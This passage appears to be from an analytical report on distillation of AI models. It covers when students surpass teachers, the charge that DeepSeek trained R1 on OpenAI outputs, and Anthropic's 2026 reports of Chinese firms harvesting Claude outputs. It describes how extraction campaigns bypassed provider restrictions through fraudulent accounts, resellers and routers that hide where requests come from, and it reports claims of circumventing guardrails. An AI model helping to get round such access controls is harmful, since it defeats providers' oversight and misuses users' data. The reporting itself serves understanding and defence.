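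A student can beat a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. If the teacher has a 70% chance of being right each time it answers a yes-or-no question, its most common answer over many attempts will nearly always be correct. Repeated attempts don't help if the teacher always gets the same 30% of questions wrong.

The chess model with a rating limit of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves vary less, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one who does. This is discouraging for anyone who copies a leading model, because its errors are probably more systematic than a beginner's. A leader can also lower its own model's temperature or take a majority vote over several attempts, so these methods give followers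 no advantage. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that an expert could not.

Students can gain much more when their teachers' errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on statements about fictional people and places by 100 simulated experts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the correct answer was usually the most common one, even when only a fifth of the experts gave it. The researchers built this independence into the data, and a follower can't count on finding it in real models.

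### Keeping only answers that pass a check

A follower that can check answers doesn't need a teacher that is right most of the time. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, eight independent attempts will include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. If the follower discards the failures, its student trains only on successes and may learn to reliably solve problems that the teacher usually gets wrong.

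Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, tested such a filter using one model as both student and teacher. The student saw a mathematics problem and wrote an attempt. The teacher, a copy that also saw a reference solution, scored each token of the attempt. The standard method trains on every attempt, but in these experiments only about 30% reached a correct answer. Their version trained only on attempts with a correct final answer.

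| Model size | Gain without the filter | Gain with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 billion | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 8 billion | 0.1 points | 3.2 points |

The gains are averages over three competition mathematics tests, measured against the model before training. Each student therefore beat the model that taught it, at least when that model was not given a solution.

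Besides adding the filter, Hossain and colleagues chose the shortest correct attempt, gave the teacher another of the model's attempts in place of the reference solution, and generated many more attempts. But when they varied the two main factors separately, the correctness of the student's attempt affected accuracy more than the correctness of what the teacher saw.

Filtering works only where answers can be checked reliably, as in much of mathematics and programming. It also requires some successful attempts to keep. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, uses an outside frontier model as the teacher because a student with 4 billion parameters usually lacks the skill to learn from its own attempts at realistic web tasks. A follower would have no successful attempts to collect for problems that even the leader never solves.

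### Students with a stronger base model

A student may also start out more capable than its teacher. OpenAI researchers studied this case to find out whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a weak model took the place of the human supervisor.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do, and calculated how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

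$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language classification tasks when it was taught by a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

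Burns and colleagues think the labels mainly show the student which task to do, because the student already learned much of the relevant ability in pretraining. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But when a student was far stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. The researchers expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

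A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's error and likewise recommends against training too long on weak labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers sometimes improved stronger students in pretraining too, and that making a teacher larger or training it for longer could make the student worse.

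A follower with a better base model than the leader's could therefore surpass the leader by learning from its outputs. But copying would then help the follower use an advantage it had already built in pretraining, which Gudibande and colleagues considered the main source of a model's ability.

### Combining specialist teachers

Followers can also learn from more than one teacher. If one company's model is best at mathematics and another's at programming, a student that learned each skill from the better model could be stronger overall than either teacher.

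Abreu and colleagues tested this idea with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts in their fictional world. With enough experts, the student's answers were nearly all correct, provided that the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the student can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here $r$ is an expert's score on a question and $g$ is the share of that question's training examples that come from that expert. Each expert has to supply more of the data on questions where it scores higher. A follower can arrange this by sending mathematics prompts to the best mathematics model and coding prompts to the best coding model.

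Connecting facts from different experts was harder. On questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, a student with 1 billion parameters scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It scored above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Developers now combine specialists of their own by on-policy distillation. The teacher's score for each token of the student's answer usually compares the probability that the teacher $\pi_T$ gives the token with the one that the student $\pi_S$ gave it:

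$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3. The student trains on text it wrote itself, so it gets feedback on its own mistakes, which the teacher's examples would not provide. It also gets feedback on each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one reward for a whole attempt. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba used this method for its small Qwen3 models and got better results than with reinforcement learning in roughly a tenth of the computing time.

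The teachers are often no larger than the student. They start from the same model, and reinforcement learning then makes each one a specialist. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten such specialists, according to Hugging Face, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a similar number for DeepSeek-V4. The developer of GLM-5 used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore skills that had weakened during later training.

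*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Xiaomi, measured how much of three specialist models' ability a single student retains. The researchers trained specialists in mathematics, software engineering and following instructions from the same 30-billion-parameter model, then distilled all three back into it. The student kept 94% of the specialists' gains on average, compared with 88% for reinforcement learning on all three areas at once and 82% for fine-tuning on text from the specialists.

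Xiaomi also used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. These are some of the scores from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), in percent:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools for customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
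| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its specialist teachers on only some benchmarks, and by less than two points. On BrowseComp, it closed less than a third of the gap. Its small wins may not come from imitation, since Xiaomi's default method adds rewards for good results to the teachers' scores. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) credits this extra reward with letting the student in the later MiMo-V2.5 go beyond the limits of any single teacher.

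A student can also overshoot its teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, used reinforcement learning to turn a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into one specialist for mathematics and another for code. They then trained the original model to move in the same direction as its teachers had, but 25% further. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\lambda = 1.25$, the student aims for

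$$\log \pi_S = \log \pi_T + (\lambda - 1)(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_0)$$

apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student had scored 46.4% in mathematics and 60.6% in code, about the same as the specialists' 46.0% and 61.2%. Overshooting raised its scores to 47.7% and 62.0%. When the researchers tried $\lambda = 1.5$ with single teachers, training could become unstable and results got worse.

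The gains didn't arise merely because the teachers had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics specialist to only 46.9%, whereas a student that overshot this teacher alone reached 48.0% in 50 steps. But overshooting didn't let a small student catch up with a much larger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter student reached only 45.3% in mathematics, whereas its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%.

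Companies distilling a rival's model would probably get worse results than these in-house experiments, even if the API gave them token probabilities. Ma and colleagues found that training is much more stable when all the teachers descend from the same model as the student, which rival companies' models don't. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) cites evidence that adding teachers can lower results because their knowledge conflicts. However, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on data collected in advance matched on-policy distillation. If that also holds for text from rivals' models, outsiders are at less of a disadvantage than the in-house comparisons suggest.

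### Reinforcement learning after copying

A distilled model can be trained further with reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from the task, such as whether a program passes its tests. This reward does not depend on what the original teacher would have written, so the teacher's level does not limit this stage.

Copying also supplies the early successes that this stage needs. If a model solves a type of task once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including at least one success to reward. If copying raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%.

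MiMo-V2-Flash went through both stages. Xiaomi first fine-tuned it on millions of examples with answers written by the company's own specialist models, which is ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning then produced new specialists that scored 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 67.8%, and 82.6% on HMMT, up from 76.9%. The lower scores are the fine-tuned model's, so these figures don't show whether the new specialists also surpassed the models that had written the examples.

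Yang and colleagues' mathematics model improved more. They started with a small Qwen3 model that Alibaba had distilled from larger ones. Reinforcement learning on 57,000 difficult problems raised its average score on four competition tests from 15.4% to 46.0%. But the starting score understates the distilled model's ability, because the researchers used it with its long-reasoning mode switched off.

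Developers can also repeat this process. Xiaomi's report describes a cycle in which more reinforcement learning turns a distilled student into stronger specialists, and the student then learns from them. After the first round, the developer no longer needs an outside teacher.

This independence requires expensive infrastructure. To train MiMo-V2-Flash on more than 100,000 coding tasks, Xiaomi built a system that could run over 10,000 separate software environments at once. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can replace such work and expects developers with little compute to still have to build these environments and do reinforcement learning themselves.

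### When the teacher knows more than the student can see

Some of a teacher's success may depend on information the student never gets. Suppose a teacher looks up a document and answers "yes" or "no" based on what it finds. If the student sees only the question, and the document supports each answer half the time, the student's best imitation is to give each answer a 50% chance, no matter how many examples it trains on.

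Hossain and colleagues prove a general version of this. A student can at best match the teacher's average behavior over everything the hidden material might have been. The remaining error equals the amount of information the hidden material carries about the teacher's next token.

They also measured how much hidden information helps. They cut off the 1.7-billion-parameter model's failed attempts partway and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 37% of the time on its own and 77% of the time when given the reference solution. For attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 95% and 99%. This helps explain why the filter worked, since it moved training to cases where the teacher relied little on information the student lacked.

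Imitating a better-informed teacher can teach false confidence. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, examined models that answer questions about small details in images. The teacher saw an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, while the student saw the whole image. Students trained with four published methods said "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. That model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions, because their teacher had never needed to search for the detail.

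Dai and colleagues addressed this problem by having the student find the evidence itself. They rewarded it for zooming in on the region the teacher had seen, and trained it to zoom when it was likely to fail without a closer look. Across six benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.5 points higher on average than one trained by plain imitation, and it affirmed fewer false claims than students trained with the four earlier methods.

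A rival that copies a commercial AI agent may face the same problem. If the agent searches the web or reasons at length but returns only its final reply, the rival's model may learn to state conclusions confidently without first searching or reasoning. The rival would then need to train its model to do both.

### What is left of the cap

The claim that a copier can never overtake the leader holds only in a narrow case. A follower that only imitates one leading model, on tasks where it can't check the answers, is limited to roughly what that model would achieve without its random mistakes. Overshooting might add a point or two, but API customers can't use that technique. A follower that copies first and then trains its model independently on tasks with a reliable check doesn't face this limit.

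A follower can beat the model it copied and still trail the leader, because the leader keeps improving in the meantime. In the toy model, the copying loss $\delta$ is negative when the student surpasses its teacher. With the starting values, the leader gains six points between finishing a model and the follower finishing its copy, so the follower's own work would have to raise the student more than six points above its teacher to take the lead. If that work took another three months, the student would have to be more than 10.5 points above its teacher.

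Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leader later, because followers who replicate others' work avoid much of the cost of research. But leaders can apply reinforcement learning to their newest models, and Epoch AI thinks that developers with less compute are more likely to trail the leaders in innovation than to outpace them. The comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 addresses whether any follower has overtaken a leader in practice.

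## The charge that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI says that people at DeepSeek collected its models' outputs to help build competing models. DeepSeek staff probably did collect some, but the public evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on them is weak. DeepSeek's own experiments suggest that R1 would have been about as good at mathematics and science without copied reasoning. But R1's base model learned from web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

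### From the release of R1 to the OpenAI memo

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, anyone could download it, and press reports put its cost at around $6 million. Investors began to doubt that AI companies needed to spend so much on chips, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

OpenAI soon suspected copying. It opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into how DeepSeek had obtained its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Press reports that month said Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024.

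In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought the US lead was closer to three months than to the 18 months some in the industry claimed.

Much of the committee's evidence came from American AI companies. Industry leaders alleged that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its guardrails to extract reasoning. It also said DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models "to grade model responses and filter and transform training data", as quoted in Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’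 Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

OpenAI sent the committee another memo on February 12, 2026. In passages quoted by The News International, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, including by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from US models "for distillation". DeepSeek and its parent company, the trading firm High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

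OpenAI's memo was largely about what happened after R1. Deccan Chronicle reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting outputs to train R1's successor, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank brief, describes extraction continuing over the year after R1's release. The memo is therefore weaker evidence about R1 itself than some coverage implied.

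### Whether DeepSeek collected outputs

Politicians and journalists often treated three claims as one: that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs, that it trained R1 on them, and that R1 would have been much worse without them. The House committee's report called distillation "highly likely", but its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material. After the 2026 memo, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that DeepSeek's makers had "ripped off OpenAI" to build it (Taipei Times, 2026). In testimony to the committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1".

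The evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs is fairly good, though it comes from competitors. OpenAI can see who sends requests and what they ask for, and it has made similar allegations since January 2025. But its public allegations include no logs or count of exchanges, whereas Anthropic later gave counts for the campaigns it reported. A few dozen accounts would have been enough to collect a useful dataset. If 30 accounts had split the 59,029 requests behind the s1 experiment, each would have sent fewer than 2,000.

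Some of the traffic may have had an ordinary purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini, which meant running those models on test questions. DeepSeek also had GPT-4 Turbo judge models' answers on two benchmarks and GPT-4o label answers as safe or unsafe. These requests would have looked to OpenAI like DeepSeek employees using its models to grade responses, which is part of what OpenAI alleged. DeepSeek notes that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so even routine testing could have required a workaround.

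But testing would not explain DeepSeek's alleged use of OpenAI's models to filter and transform training data, and it does not obviously explain the large amounts of data that Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed.

### Whether the outputs entered R1's training

A provider can't see what a customer does with its model's replies. OpenAI may have recognized requests that looked like attempts to produce training data, but only DeepSeek's records could show directly what R1 was trained on.

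DeepSeek denied the charge when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on September 17, 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The expanded paper also describes where R1's examples came from. DeepSeek first trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, entirely by reinforcement learning and used it to write several solutions to each of thousands of problems. It kept the correct, readable solutions and had people and language models rewrite them in a more conversational style. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a new model on these solutions, trained it further by reinforcement learning, and used it to write the 600,000 reasoning examples for both R1 and its small students. When DeepSeek needed a model to judge answers during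 training, it used its own V3.

If that description is complete, OpenAI's models did no grading or filtering for R1, and OpenAI's allegation is wrong or concerns other work. But the description doesn't name the language model that first rewrote traces in the conversational style, and it gives few details about the origin of roughly 178,000 general examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it also licenses data from suppliers, and outsiders can't check who or what wrote that text.

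DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the Nature paper. The expanded preprint says the data is public but gives its address only as "xxx". It also says DeepSeek attached the data for the reviewers. A critic complains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text devotes only one sentence to the training data.

Outside experts mostly found the denial credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be certain that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other groups' attempts to replicate the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

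The denial is also narrower than the accusation. As reported, it covers reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but not the use of those models for grading or for writing other kinds of text.

### OpenAI's text on the open web

DeepSeek acknowledged that V3-Base, the base model for R1, had trained on some of OpenAI's outputs. It says the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have acquired knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's text in the cooldown, the final phase of pretraining.

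A follower can absorb a leader's outputs this way without querying the leader's model. People post ChatGPT's answers in forums, articles and code repositories, and any developer that crawls the web collects them. The developer needs no account and sends no requests, so bans, identity checks and traffic limits can't stop it. Even if OpenAI had blocked every DeepSeek employee from the start, V3-Base would still have been trained on these pages.

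But copying from the web is slower and less precise than copying through an API. V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, so any OpenAI text in it was at least six months old when R1 came out and came from models older than o1. The web pages could have contained ChatGPT's explanations and worked solutions, but not o1's long reasoning traces, which OpenAI also hid from users.

The follower can't choose the prompts, either, and it gets correct and incorrect answers mixed together. In the toy model, this means a longer delay $d$ and a larger copying loss $\delta$ than with direct collection. The open web might therefore help a follower build a better base model, but it's a poor source for copying a leader's newest skill.

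### What R1-Zero learned without examples

R1-Zero is the best evidence of what DeepSeek could do alone. DeepSeek trained it directly from V3-Base with reinforcement learning, without showing it any example traces. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format, so no other model's judgment was involved. The training method then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

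$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 use the right format. Each correct attempt then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The table compares R1-Zero with the final R1 and o1. Scores are in percent, and those for o1 come from OpenAI's own reports.

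| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1-Zero was already about as good as o1 at mathematics and science. The later training stages, which did use example traces, added little in mathematics, and the final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA. The first version of the R1 paper reported a lower AIME score for R1-Zero, 71.0% (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025), but that was still far above V3-Base's 15.6%.

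If DeepSeek trained the final R1 on OpenAI's outputs, those outputs therefore contributed little to its ability in mathematics and science, but they may have contributed more to its progress in programming. The Aider score rose from 25.6% to 44.8% after DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on its 800,000 examples, which included software-engineering data that the paper describes only briefly.

R1-Zero also interrupted its own reasoning with the word "wait" more often as training went on, which suggests it did not simply inherit the habit. It almost never did this early on, did it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and did it much more often after step 8,000. A base model that had learned from many long reasoning traces would probably have done this from the start.

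The experiment doesn't show how good V3-Base would have been without OpenAI's text. That matters because the method depended on a base model that already guessed fairly well. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, explains this dependence in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

V3-Base averaged 15.6% on AIME. At that success rate, 16 attempts at a problem have a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer to reward. If OpenAI's text had greatly improved V3-Base's answers, R1-Zero's success would be partly due to OpenAI.

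V3-Base's scores give some reason to doubt that DeepSeek gained much from OpenAI's outputs. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months before the cutoff for V3-Base's training data, scored 9.3% on AIME, so V3-Base had already surpassed it in this kind of mathematics. This isn't conclusive, because a model can outperform the models whose outputs it was trained on. DeepSeek's experiment with an older Qwen model isn't conclusive either, because that model's training text could also have included ChatGPT's answers. A direct test would be to train V3-Base again without OpenAI's text, which would cost several million dollars.

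### The $5.6 million figure

R1's low reported cost made some people suspect copying. Just Security, for example, says the reports of extraction show that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". But the $5.6 million figure is mostly the cost of pretraining V3, and copying R1's reasoning from OpenAI would not have reduced that cost.

DeepSeek published the figure in its December 2024 report on V3. It covers 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Scientific American correctly describes it as the cost of the base model, but CyberScoop describes it as the cost of R1's final training run. R1 cost another $294,000, of which $202,000 was for R1-Zero.

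The chip-hours are plausible for a model of V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That works out at about 330 trillion operations per second on each chip, or a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek credits V3's efficiency to designing hardware and software together, as Jiang reports in *DeepSeek paper offers new details on how it used 2,048 Nvidia chips*. With that many chips, the run would have taken about eight weeks. The House committee later gave some of the credit for R1 to Nvidia, writing in a letter about the company's records that its support had allowed DeepSeek to "dramatically improve R1".

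The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips only for the final run. High-Flyer invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek and gave it access to a computer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to CyberScoop. The analytics company SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to 60,000 Nvidia chips. The $294,000 for R1 also excludes some of the work, namely preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

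If DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's reasoning traces instead of training R1-Zero, it would have saved at most $202,000 in chip time, about 3% of the combined cost of the V3 and R1 runs. Copying could have saved much more on research, which these figures omit. DeepSeek tried and abandoned at least two other approaches to reasoning, one that rewarded individual steps and another that searched through possible solutions as game-playing programs do. OpenAI's outputs might have helped it find a better approach sooner. But o1's release may have provided some of the same help by showing every other lab that training a model to reason at length could work.

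## The campaigns against Claude reported in 2026

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs, mostly to train their own models. At its peak, the largest campaign produced more exchanges (a request to the model and its reply) in a day than the total number of examples DeepSeek had used to distill R1. Large-scale collection very probably took place, since other American companies have reported it too. It is far less certain how much it improved the Chinese companies' models.

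### Three disclosures

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. On February 23, 2026, it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had nevertheless generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a bigger campaign. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

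In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much higher figure for Alibaba and new figures for four other companies, including Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and Xiaomi. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no figures for them.

| Disclosure | Company | Reporting window | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 million | |
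| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million | |
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 | |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
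| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are accurate only if each campaign filled its whole window. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. DeepSeek's two weeks may have been unusually busy, so they are a poor basis for estimating a yearly total.

Adding the two Alibaba figures would count some traffic twice, because both cover May 1 to June 5. If the traffic in the June figure was spread evenly, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges fell in those five weeks. The other 128 million exchanges in the September figure would then have come in the next eight weeks, at 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alibaba may have sped up that much, but Anthropic may also have discovered later that more of the early traffic was Alibaba's.

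Traffic from a single account could look ordinary. The June figure works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer using a coding agent can easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders have to rely on its description of them. It says it attributed the February campaigns by comparing network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

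The figures for individual companies are less certain than the overall finding that Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs in bulk, because it is harder to tell which company sent the requests. The accused companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, whose networks serve many customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

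Other providers' reports support that overall finding. Just Security notes that Google documented similar attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models. But the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, compiled Anthropic's February and June counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and labeled them allegations that nobody had independently verified.

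Anthropic also had political reasons to publicize the campaigns. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, pointed out that the February disclosure came while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for stricter export controls on China. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic wanted the government's help against distillation, which existing export controls didn't cover. But the disclosures also showed prospective investors that rivals could copy Claude, which was against Anthropic's business interests.

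### What the companies wanted from Claude

All three companies named in February targeted skills at which Claude was especially good. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and tool use. Moonshot targeted those as well as data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning on a wide range of tasks. It also had Claude rewrite answers to politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

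DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that there were too few exchanges to have a substantial effect and that DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or preparing its own grading model.

The later campaigns focused more on reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks, and used it to fine-tune three generations of Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7. Zhipu had Claude judge outputs, filter training data, and write new tasks with solutions. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also sought cybersecurity skills. It gave up on Claude Fable and instead collected answers from another American company's best model, using an older Claude model mainly to grade them.

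Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude for some work other than distillation. Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation project. A leader's model can therefore speed up a follower's own research, even if the follower never trains on its outputs. Blocking the collection of training data would not remove this benefit if the follower still had some access to the model.

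After the February disclosure, the blog Interconnected argued that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled because independent laboratories struggle to get good data. This explanation fits Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi less well, because both are large companies with many customers. But those customers may have made distillation easier, because they write realistic prompts every day. Lambert says finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning dataset today.

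Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began just as a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic therefore suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather such conversations, though the timing is only circumstantial evidence. Some of the conversations contained personal or company data, and one exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

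Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and gave some customers Claude's answers in place of their own models'. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. If Anthropic is right, anyone who tested a Kimi model through Moonshot's own service at the time may have been measuring Claude. Testers can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

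### How quickly copying starts

Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training, so it could still use the new outputs.

Collecting outputs takes little of the three months that the toy model allows for copying. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a company could gather 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, in less than seven hours. The 59,029 requests used for s1 would take about half an hour. If a provider took a week to detect a campaign, the company would already have a useful dataset.

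The switch shows when MiniMax began collecting the new outputs, but not how soon they improved its model. Lambert reports that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great difficulty replacing older teachers with the strongest models, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. MiniMax may have had the same difficulty.

### From exchanges to tokens

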